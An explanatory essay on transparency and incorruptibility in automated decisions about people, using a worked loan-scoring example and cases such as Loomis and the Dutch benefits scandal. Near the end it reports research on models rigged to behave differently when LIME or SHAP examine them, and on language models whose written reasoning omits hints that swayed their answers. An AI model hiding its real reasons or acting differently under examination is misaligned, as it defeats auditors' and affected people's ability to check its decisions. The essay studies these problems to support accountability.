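# Transparent and Incorruptible AI Decisions in High-Stakes Cases

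## What is asked of a machine that decides about people

Banks, public agencies, employers and courts use software to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. According to *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), from the European Banking Authority (EBA), 92% of EU banks use some form of AI. The EBA lists credit scoring among the uses. The people affected want to be able to understand and check these decisions, and to know that nobody can manipulate them for private gain. The first demand is called transparency, and the second is called incorruptibility, a less common term.

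The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky included transparency and incorruptibility in a list of requirements for machines that take over social functions from people. The list appears in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014), which they wrote for a Cambridge University Press handbook after circulating a draft marked 2011. The text is much older than the systems lenders use today, but its opening example has held up well.

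### The mortgage example

A bank uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never receives an applicant's race, which is partly why the bank adopted it. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. Someone then tests the algorithm on ten genuine applicants whom a separate panel of human judges considers equally qualified, and it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

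If the bank uses a complicated neural network (a model whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights set in training), Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to discover why, or even how, race affects the outcome. If the bank uses a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, an auditor can read the questions and might find that the algorithm uses addresses to mark down people who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas.

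The bank's defence fails because other features in the data can reveal race. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that a typical dataset has many features that each correlate slightly with race or sex, and that enough of them together reveal a person's group even though none does alone. If race helps predict the outcome, the learning algorithm can reconstruct it from the remaining features after the bank deletes it, and arrive at essentially the same model. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) names postal codes, surnames and occupations as features that can carry the same information as race.

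A real case resembles the example. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), alleged that the lender Earnest used the average loan default rate of the applicant's college or university in its model, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to stop using the variable. Because the case settled, the allegation was not proven in court.

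To isolate the effect of neighbourhood, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small language models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. One version kept the original neighbourhood data. The other replaced it with data from a majority-White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income, without changing anything about the applicant. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. An explicit instruction to ignore the neighbourhood roughly halved that model's average gap.

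These models had more explicit demographic information than the imagined bank's, because the prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share. The prompt also left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the other information. The experiment is good evidence that neighbourhood alone can change a decision, but much weaker evidence of how often real lenders' systems behave this way.

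*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits a real lender, using data on 79,251 personal loans from an online platform that excludes race and gender from its model and approves and prices loans without human intervention. The racial error was the opposite of the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers got favourable terms for their actual risk. Women got worse terms than men. When Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the lender's variables, it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected both errors, but US fair-lending law forbids it. The profit figures cover only people who received loans, so they can't show whether the platform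 wrongly turned others away. They still undercut the bank's defence, because they show that leaving race out of a model doesn't guarantee that it treats racial groups equally.

### The demands on the list

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that when an algorithm, such as a bank's software, takes over thinking with a social side that people used to do, it should meet the requirements society already placed on those people. Nobody applies these standards to other machines, most of which, they say, raise no new ethical question. Designing a robot arm that avoids crushing people, for example, is morally much like designing a flame-retardant sofa.

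The mortgage example illustrates the requirement that a system be transparent to inspection. The chapter does not separate two audiences for this transparency, though what satisfies one may be useless to the other. One is the programmer or auditor who examines the model. The other is the applicant whom every bank turns down and who cannot find out why "even in principle".

An algorithm should also be predictable to the people it governs. Courts follow precedent so that people can sign contracts and plan their lives knowing how a court will treat them, though an engineer may see no sense in tying future decisions to past ones when technology keeps improving. A lender that silently replaces its model every month might make more accurate predictions but leave its customers unable to tell how it will treat them.

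Robustness against manipulation matters wherever someone gains from a wrong answer. The chapter's example is a vision system that scans airline luggage for weapons. An adversary will deliberately search for flaws in it, such as a failure to detect a pistol when a certain shape is placed beside it. Ordinary accuracy tests don't cover such flaws because ordinary luggage doesn't contain these shapes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observed that security engineers treated robustness as nearly their whole job, while it seldom appeared in machine-learning journals.

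They also ask who takes the blame when the system fails. Officials already avoid blame by following procedures that spread responsibility until nobody holds any, and a machine with no interests of its own would make this even easier. Giving an official the power to override the machine may not help much. The official will be held personally responsible for an override that goes wrong but can blame the machine for anything else, so accepting the output is safer for their career.

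The chapter closes this discussion by listing responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream ...". It treats all of these as criteria that already apply to people who perform social functions. It does not define incorruptibility. The closest concept is robustness against manipulation, but that does not cover a bank employee who takes a bribe and approves a friend's loan by hand while the algorithm works correctly. Incorruptibility therefore needs a wider definition, which is that no one can turn a decision to private advantage by improperly influencing the system or the people around it.

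### The parts of an automated decision

An invented loan case makes the pieces concrete. A person applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's system uses two features, meaning facts about the applicant in the form of numbers: a monthly income of 2,900 euros and monthly payments of 900 euros on existing debts. The second figure is the one in the bank's records. The model is the rule that turns features into a prediction, and here it is a single line, with both amounts in thousands of euros:

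log-odds of repayment = −0.85 + 0.9 × monthly income − 1.6 × monthly debt payments

The odds of repayment are the probability that the applicant repays divided by the probability that they do not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Models of this form are called logistic regression, and *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* describes them as a common way to produce a score. In practice, a learning algorithm would set the three constants to fit past loans. Each extra thousand euros of monthly income multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and each extra thousand of debt payments cuts them to about a fifth.

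For this applicant the sum is −0.85 + 2.61 − 1.44 = 0.32. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−L) converts log-odds L into a probability, here 0.58, which is the applicant's score. The bank approves only applicants who score at least 0.60, so it refuses this application.

The threshold deserves as much attention as the model, because data alone cannot determine it. *Classification* shows that a threshold of 0.5 produces the fewest errors, but it is the right choice only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank B, and turning away a good customer costs it G. At repayment probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p) × B from approving and p × G from refusing. Approving has the lower expected loss when p exceeds B / (B + G). A threshold of 0.60 means that the bank counts a bad loan as 1.5 times as costly as a lost good customer. If that ratio were 1.2, the threshold would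 fall to about 0.55, and the same applicant with the same score would get the loan.

Several parties surround this calculation:

- the vendor, who builds the system
- the decision maker, here the bank, which uses the system and answers for the decision
- the decision subject, here the applicant
- the reviewer, a person or body that later examines whether the decision was right

The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes a "provider" that develops a system from a "deployer" that uses it under its own authority. One firm can be both, but often is not, which affects how much the decision maker knows about the system. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports on a 2024 survey of 118 UK financial firms, in which a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers. Of the firms, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely.

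The applicant in the loan case knows less than any of the others. The formula is on this page so that a reader can check each step, but it stands in for a model that the applicant cannot see. Real models are also much larger. Fintech underwriting models often rely on thousands of proprietary variables, according to Coots and colleagues.

### Decisions with and without a person

The system might send the refusal directly to the applicant, or a loan officer might look at the score of 0.58, read the file and then decide. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* separates these cases by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

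Whether a decision counts as solely automated then depends on whether the human involvement is "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposes criteria for this in its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*. The person must understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because this must happen in every case. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. If a loan officer clicks "confirm" on every score under 0.60, the decision is still solely automated. A personnel manager who reviews clock-in data and then chooses to issue a warning for lateness has made a decision with a machine's help.

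Organisations can misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO talked to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions and do not realise it. Canada's federal government avoids part of this problem by regulating both solely and partly automated decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, its rules apply even when a system only shows an officer a score or a summary and the officer makes the final decision. That seems the sounder approach if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about officials' incentives, since an officer who is free to depart from the score may still never do so.

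### High stakes and complexity

A case is high-stakes when a wrong decision does severe harm that is hard to reverse. Regulators use checklists to identify such cases. Under the AI Act's *Article 7*, before adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, the European Commission must weigh factors including the intensity of the possible harm, whether people can realistically opt out, how much weaker they are than the organisation using the system, and how easily the outcome can be corrected. In Canada, departments answer 65 risk questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which assigns their system to one of four impact levels, partly by how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. In an earlier version, the Secretariat described decisions at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual".

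Reversing a decision does not always reverse its effects. A bank can lift a mistaken freeze on an account within a day, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. The automatic refusal of an online credit application falls somewhere in the middle of the scale of seriousness. The ICO lists it as an example of a significant decision, but it is plainly less serious than a refusal of asylum.

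Complexity is a separate matter and has two sources. One is the number of facts and the way they interact, so that the weight of one depends on the others. The loan formula has no such interaction, because a euro of debt shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the income. The other source is a rule that takes judgment to apply. Canada's guide exempts a system that only enforces a legal minimum age of 18, because checking an age replaces nobody's judgment. Applying a rule that applicants must be "suitable" would take judgment.

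Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 US federal judges an invented car accident case and asked which state's law governed the damages. The damages came to $750,000 under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped them at $250,000. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to apply a looser standard and pick the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

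This comparison is fairly damning for the judges under the fixed rule. It is harder to interpret under the standard, as Posner and Saran acknowledge, because a standard gives judges discretion, and a judge who chose the other state may have been exercising it. A system's accuracy score is therefore less meaningful when a rule requires more judgment, because the answer key is easier to dispute.

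## What transparency means and why it is owed

The applicant in the loan case could ask the bank to be transparent and mean any of four things:

- notice that a system took part in the decision, since the applicant may otherwise assume that a loan officer read the file
- the system's rules and data, such as the two features it uses, the threshold of 0.60 and the kind of past loans behind it
- the computation, which here is the formula with its three constants
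- the record of the applicant's own case: an income of 2,900 euros, debt payments of 900 euros, a score of 0.58 and a refusal

The bank could supply any one of these and withhold the rest, and the choice can affect who gets a loan. Suppose the applicant really pays 800 euros a month on existing debts. With that figure, the score would be 0.62 and the bank would approve the loan. The applicant can find the mistake by comparing the record with a bank statement, which takes no mathematics. Seeing the formula alone wouldn't help, because it is working as intended.

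### Rules, code and runs

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency in computational systems. Functional transparency means knowing the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the program's code carries out that rule. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, with the actual data and hardware. She argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

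The loan formula gives functional transparency, but it would not reveal that a programmer had entered debt payments in euros instead of thousands of euros, an error that would cause almost every applicant with any debt to be rejected. Experts make such mistakes too. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, computed the same quantity with two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had missed.

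Her example of a problem in the data is more relevant here. Some software uses the number of earlier arrests to help predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the police arrest members of one race more often for the same conduct, the scores reflect that bias. Someone reading the algorithm or the code would see only a sensible-looking variable called "prior arrests". To find the problem, they would have to know how the police produced the arrest counts.

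The kind of transparency people need depends on what they can do with it. A person affected by a decision needs notice, the record of the case and the main rules in plain words. A programmer repairing a fault needs the code. An auditor looking for discrimination needs scores and outcomes for many people, but may not need the formula. Citizens deciding whether a public agency should use such a system need to know its purpose and error rate. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, calls this last kind "outward" transparency and considers it easy to achieve, because an organisation only has to be honest about why it uses a system, what the system can't do, and when people are dealing with a machine.

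### Where opacity comes from

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources, each of which needs a different remedy. One is secrecy, when a company or state hides how its system works, and a court or legislature can order it to stop. Another is lack of expertise, since most people can't read code or statistics. If a bank published its formula, an applicant who had never heard of log-odds couldn't use it without a translation or someone to help.

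The remaining source of opacity is scale. A machine-learning model fits a great many numbers at once and does not work in steps of the size people use when they reason, so even its builders may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. This is the only kind of opacity that Creel sets out to analyse. Fintech models with thousands of variables probably have this problem, and neither a disclosure order nor a translator would solve it. The options are to use a simpler model or to give a simplified account of the complicated one, which may not be accurate.

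The sources often occur together, and then it is convenient for a vendor to talk about scale when the immediate obstacle is secrecy.

### Loomis and the Dutch benefits scandal

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge had a report with his scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit more crimes. The scores were high, and the judge referred to them when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison.

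COMPAS uses 137 questions, according to Walmsley, including whether a parent ever went to jail and how often the person moved house in the past year. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the calculation as a trade secret. Loomis argued on appeal that sentencing him with the help of a calculation he could not examine violated his right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed, reasoning that he could check the answers and the criminal record used for the score, and that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence. The court also required future reports to carry warnings, including one that the developer's secrecy prevents disclosure of how the program weighs the answers.

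So Loomis had notice and much of the record of his own case, but not the rule. He could have corrected a false answer, but he had no way to argue that the program gave a factor too much weight. A warning that the weights are secret does not let a defendant make that argument.

Outsiders could still test COMPAS as a whole without seeing its formula. Walmsley cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that among people who did not go on to reoffend, African Americans were almost twice as likely as Caucasians to be labelled higher risk. He also cites a study by Dressel and Farid in which the program predicted no better than untrained people. It is harder to say what the racial gap proves, because when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score that means the same probability for each group can't also produce equal rates of false alarms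 and missed reoffenders in both. As Walmsley points out, statistics can expose unfairness to a group, but unfairness to one person is much harder to confirm because someone can usually find a plausible defence of a single decision.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a learning algorithm to help assess benefit claims. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) reports that the algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When parents tried to challenge the system, officials said that they themselves could not access its inputs, and some reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". Wrongly accused families went bankrupt or broke apart, and the state took thousands of children into foster care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

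A duty to give reasons would have achieved little by itself at the Dutch authority, because its officials had no reasons to pass on. In Loomis's case, a court could have ordered the company to open its files, but the Dutch authority would first have had to reorganise its work so that the people accountable for a decision could see what it was based on.

Busuioc and colleagues object more generally to treating explanation as a replacement for disclosure. The organisation under scrutiny writes the explanation, chooses what goes into it and keeps the underlying material to itself. Disclosure means handing over the documents or data. These are harder to read, and most citizens never will read them, but journalists, lawyers and academics can use them to check what the organisation says about itself. An applicant may well prefer a short explanation from the bank, but that explanation is more useful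 if someone else can check whether it is true.

### The argument for a right to explanation

Why does the bank owe the applicant any of this? The most developed answer comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A right restricts what decision makers may do. It is justified if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and has a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
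2. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put their interests to decision makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules.
3. This interest is weighty wherever people cannot avoid an institution that has power over their prospects.
4. Opaque rules and opaque algorithms threaten it.
5. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
6. Decision makers can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

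Self-advocacy covers three things people want to be able to do: have a say in the rules, plan how to meet them, and hold someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair. These require different information. To plan, the loan applicant needs to know what tends to make borrowers repay and which of those factors the bank considers. To argue about the rules or their application, the applicant needs the bank's justification for them, such as why it counts existing debt so heavily.

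Premise 5 is easy to doubt, because people sometimes challenge a decision successfully with much less than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, took a personality test for each, and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest mark. Behm had bipolar disorder, and the score was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would not have seen what the score might mean. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected them over a credit score is unlikely to know that employers use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that they are a doubtful one, and cannot dispute the employer's reason for using the score without knowing it.

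Cost is the more serious difficulty. An explanation simple enough for everyone may be too crude to use, while one tailored to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free access to experts who can interpret it, much as a caseworker helps someone through the welfare system. A general description can be enough to expose a bad rule. Australia's welfare agency detected supposed overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing for the rest of the year would appear to earn 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which they properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could contest their debts without knowing how the agency had processed their own files.

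That example works because the rule was wrong. In the loan case, the rule may be fine but the 900-euro figure may be wrong, and a high-level description would tell the applicant only that debt counts. Vredenburgh allows that credit decisions call for more personal explanations in societies where people depend heavily on loans, but her argument seems to support more than she asks for. If the interest in correcting mistakes is strong enough to justify a right, that right should include access to the record of one's own case, which is also the cheapest item on the list for a bank to provide.

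Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that an opaque system lacks legitimacy however accurate it is, drawing on research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them. He uses legitimacy in the sociological sense, to mean the belief of the governed that someone exercises power rightfully. Where nobody can explain individual decisions, he would accept published principles for the whole system, short letters giving reasons in serious cases, and a dependable review. But a persuasive false explanation also produces belief, which is a problem for an argument based on it. Vredenburgh's argument avoids this problem because a person can't plan around a false explanation or use it to correct an error.

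### Human decision makers are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may favor a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason. Society accepts a few sentences of practical justification from judges and officials and does not ask what went on in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should offer reasons at the same level. They support a right to explanation and dispute only that it should cover the system's internals.

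The double standard may have a psychological basis. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the objection into two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. He disputes the second, arguing that human thinking is hidden in much the same way in everyone, and that long experience has taught people what errors to expect from it. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, so their hidden processes can produce errors that no one anticipates. Hill's examples range from new and better concealed forms of racism to a machine that turns the universe into paper clips. *Accuracy is not all you need!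 The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the highway.

Hill is right that equal opacity doesn't mean equal danger. But testers and auditors should do most of the scrutiny his argument justifies, because a letter to one refused applicant would not reveal that the model misreads some rare kind of file. Zerilli and colleagues still have a good case about what the applicant should receive, since the 900-euro figure and a sentence about why it counted are more useful to most people than three constants.

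### Accuracy before reasons

Doctors prescribed many effective treatments long before anyone knew why they worked. Alex London, whose argument Buijsman sets out, infers from this that doctors should prefer an accurate opaque system to a less accurate one that people can understand, because the less accurate one leaves more diseases undiagnosed. If the same holds for loans, applicants should want the bank to decide correctly and shouldn't much care how it reaches its decision.

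Buijsman's main reply is that in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the decision with the system's advice, so the decision's accuracy can differ from the system's. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. People can also defer too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with a more accurate assistant put in less effort and did worse than those with a less accurate one.

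Although these results show that accuracy isn't enough, they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that in most studies the usual computer-generated explanations barely improve people's decisions, though a few studies found gains from explanations designed to make the system's answer easier to check. He concludes that a person should be able to explain the final decision, even if an opaque system assisted with it, but this doesn't help applicants whose refusals are solely automated.

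The analogy with medicine also has a weakness. Doctor and patient both want the patient to recover, and they usually find out whether that happens. A bank wants profitable loans, and it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so an applicant has little reason to trust an accuracy figure that the bank calculated only from the customers it accepted.

Cordasco and Véliz make a more careful version of the objection, which addresses the interest in self-advocacy. An explanation serves that interest only if it is true and others can check it. They argue that meeting both conditions makes decisions worse when they are open-ended, meaning that the decision maker has to discover the criteria along the way. Choosing the head of a research laboratory might be such a case. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation, and that where people are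 owed a full explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust. This seems a fair limit on Vredenburgh's argument, but it doesn't apply to the loan case, because the bank fixed its criteria before the applicant arrived.

### Disclosure without power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. One of the ten limitations they list is that transparency can be disconnected from power, in which case it changes nothing because nobody can act on what they see. Smith (2025) makes a similar point about public agencies in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*. An agency can satisfy a formal duty by telling someone why an algorithm denied them benefits, while the data sources, the vendor's commercial interests and any bias in the design stay hidden.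 Responsibility is often spread across so many organisations that it is unclear which one to blame.

Busuioc and colleagues accept that disclosure achieves little when no court, parliament or newspaper takes it up, but they blame the weakness of those bodies rather than transparency, which is only the first step. Vredenburgh similarly concedes that an explanation can't overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeal, though an appeal is of little use to people who can't tell whether they should bring one. Even if Loomis had obtained the weights, for example, they would have helped him only if the court had been willing to hear an argument that they were wrong.

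Ananny and Crawford's point therefore counts against offering transparency alone. The Dutch parents' experience suggests that people with the power to act do better when they also have information, so the point does not seem to count against transparency itself.

### Contesting what nobody understands

Walmsley tentatively proposes relying on contestability when people cannot understand a system. A person can show that a decision is wrong without knowing how the system reached it. Walmsley adds that full disclosure has drawbacks, since people may game rules they know.

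Walmsley describes three ways to build contestability into a system. A human can review the output and take responsibility for the decision. Developers can ask users during design whether the results seem accurate and fair. A successful challenge can also serve as an error signal in further training, much as a music service learns from songs that a listener rejects. Walmsley admits that this analogy is strained for COMPAS, because a defendant and the state want different things, and every defendant has a motive to call the score too high. He suggests using other signals, such as how often parole boards override the program, or whether borrowers repay despite a poor prediction. Repayment data is again missing for anyone the bank turned away.

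Buijsman's more fundamental criticism is that a person may accept every fact in a decision and still object to the reasoning, which they can't do without knowing what it was. Loomis, for example, could not have argued that the program gave one of his answers too much weight without knowing how much weight it gave that answer.

Walmsley's proposal works best for factual errors. The loan applicant can use a bank statement to prove payments of 800 euros, however complex the bank's model is. But the applicant has to know that the bank recorded 900, or at least that debt payments were the problem. People can therefore contest a decision without seeing the formula, but it is hard to do so without seeing the record. The Dutch parents tried to contest their decisions and got nowhere with officials who could not see what the system had used.

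## Whether an explanation is true of the system

Suppose the bank writes to the loan applicant that it refused the loan because of a short employment history. The applicant recently changed jobs, so they find this believable. But the model has only two inputs, income and debt payments, so employment history had nothing to do with the refusal.

This explanation is plausible but not faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. The loan formula, sent without comment, would be perfectly faithful but would convince hardly anyone. The letter is unfaithful, which does more harm because the applicant may spend a year building an employment history that the model does not use.

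Plausible explanations are also easier to produce than faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns what a good explanation sounds like, but its training doesn't tie its explanations to the model's calculation. Researchers often test explanations by asking people how convincing they are, or by comparing the words they highlight with words that people highlighted, but an unfaithful explanation can do well on both tests. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because persuading readers is a different goal from helping them decide whether to believe the system.

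### Three ways to explain a score

When a model is interpretable, its own calculation can serve as the explanation. For larger models, analysts usually rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The loan formula is simple enough for analysts to check post-hoc explanations of it against its actual calculation.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated model with a simple linear formula that holds only near one case:

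1. Create many altered copies of the applicant's data, such as an income of 2,700 euros with debt payments of 950.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Weight the copies, giving more weight to those closest to the real applicant.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores and report its coefficients.

The fit minimises the sum of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, where f is the model, g is the linear formula and w(z) is the weight of copy z. Near the loan applicant, g would add about 2.2 percentage points to the score for an extra 100 euros of income and subtract about 3.9 for an extra 100 euros of debt payments. Those figures would mislead an applicant whose score is 0.95, for whom another 100 euros of income adds only about 0.4 points. Someone therefore has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and if the model's score curves sharply within it, no linear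 formula will fit well.

Shapley-value attribution divides the gap between the loan applicant's score and a typical score among the features. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 3,200 euros and debt payments of 700, and scores 0.71. The loan applicant's score is 13.4 points lower. The method starts from the average applicant, substitutes the loan applicant's values one feature at a time, and records how far the score falls at each step. Each fall depends on the order of substitution, so the method averages over every possible order.

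| Order of substitution | Points due to income | Points due to debt payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −5.8 | −7.5 |
| Debt payments first | −6.4 | −7.0 |
| Average | −6.1 | −7.3 |

Debt payments come out as the slightly bigger reason for the low score. Two features can be ordered in only two ways, but ten can be ordered in more than 3.6 million. Software for this method, of which SHAP is the best-known example, therefore usually estimates the average.

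The result also depends on the comparison group. Suppose the bank's approved customers have an average income of 3,600 euros and average debt payments of 650. Comparing the applicant with them attributes 13.2 points of the gap to income and 8.3 to debt payments. Low income then becomes the main reason for the same refusal, although both calculations are correct.

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without describing the model's internal workings. In the loan case, the threshold of 0.60 corresponds to log-odds of about 0.405. The applicant's log-odds are 0.32, which is about 0.085 too low. Each thousand euros of debt payments subtracts 1.6 from the log-odds, so payments about 53 euros lower would have been enough. Each thousand euros of income adds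 0.9, so an income about 95 euros higher would also have been enough. In round numbers, the bank would have approved the loan with debt payments of 840 euros instead of 900, an income of 3,000 euros instead of 2,900, or an income of 2,950 with debt payments of 870.

With a larger model, a computer searches for the nearest set of inputs that gives a different result, and someone has to define "nearest". The change in debt is smaller in euros, but the change in income is smaller as a share of the current figure, at 3.3% against 5.9% for debt.

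### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

All of these explanations are true of the formula, so the bank can choose which one to give, and the applicant has no way to know what the others were. If the bank sells debt-consolidation loans, it might tell the applicant about the 60 euros of debt. If it expects complaints about how heavily it counts debt, it might talk about income instead. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that a provider whose interests differ from the recipient's can exploit having several explanations to choose from.

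Sebastian Bordt and colleagues made the general version of this argument in 2022. Post-hoc methods involve many choices, such as the comparison group or the size of the neighbourhood, and for a complex model there is usually no single correct answer to check the results against. This is a nuisance for engineers debugging their own system, but it is a bigger problem when a bank explains a refusal to an applicant, because the bank makes the choices and has more to hide. Bordt and colleagues concluded that such explanations are a poor way to achieve transparency when the two sides have opposing interests.

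A dishonest bank could go further and build a model that behaves differently under examination, using a method that Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person because they combine values that rarely occur together. Slack and colleagues added a component that detected such cases, so the model discriminated by race when given a real person's data but used a harmless decoy feature when given an artificial case. Because LIME and SHAP drew mostly on the model's behaviour on artificial cases, they often reported the decoy as the most important feature. A 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, notes that this deception barely reduced the models' accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't expose it either.

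Later researchers have looked for methods that are harder to fool. In one test in *Rule of Thumb* (2026), SHAP ranked the decoy first in 87% of its explanations of a rigged model and race first in 4%. The paper's method ranked race first in 90.5%. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the original experiment on data from COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case. They found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias substantially better than either method alone.

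These improvements help against a known trick, but a dishonest developer can presumably design the next model to evade the new detector. The bank could also leave its model alone and present, as the explanation, a second, simpler model that reaches nearly the same decisions by a fair-looking rule. Researchers call this fairwashing. An auditor can check whether the second model imitates the real one less accurately for some groups than for others, but any imitation will show some difference. The survey describes a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the real model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model itself.

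The experiments show what a dishonest lender could do, but not that lenders do it. Still, that possibility makes post-hoc explanations a weak defence against an accusation of discrimination. A bank accused of using race should expect an auditor to ask for the model and its decisions on real applications.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write out its reasons in ordinary sentences, but those reasons can differ from the ones that led to its answer. This can happen even when the model writes intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, as many current models do. A chain of thought looks more trustworthy than a post-hoc explanation because it comes first and can affect the answer.

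To test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, with hints such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that models followed the hints without mentioning them. In 2025 Anthropic tested models built for extended reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

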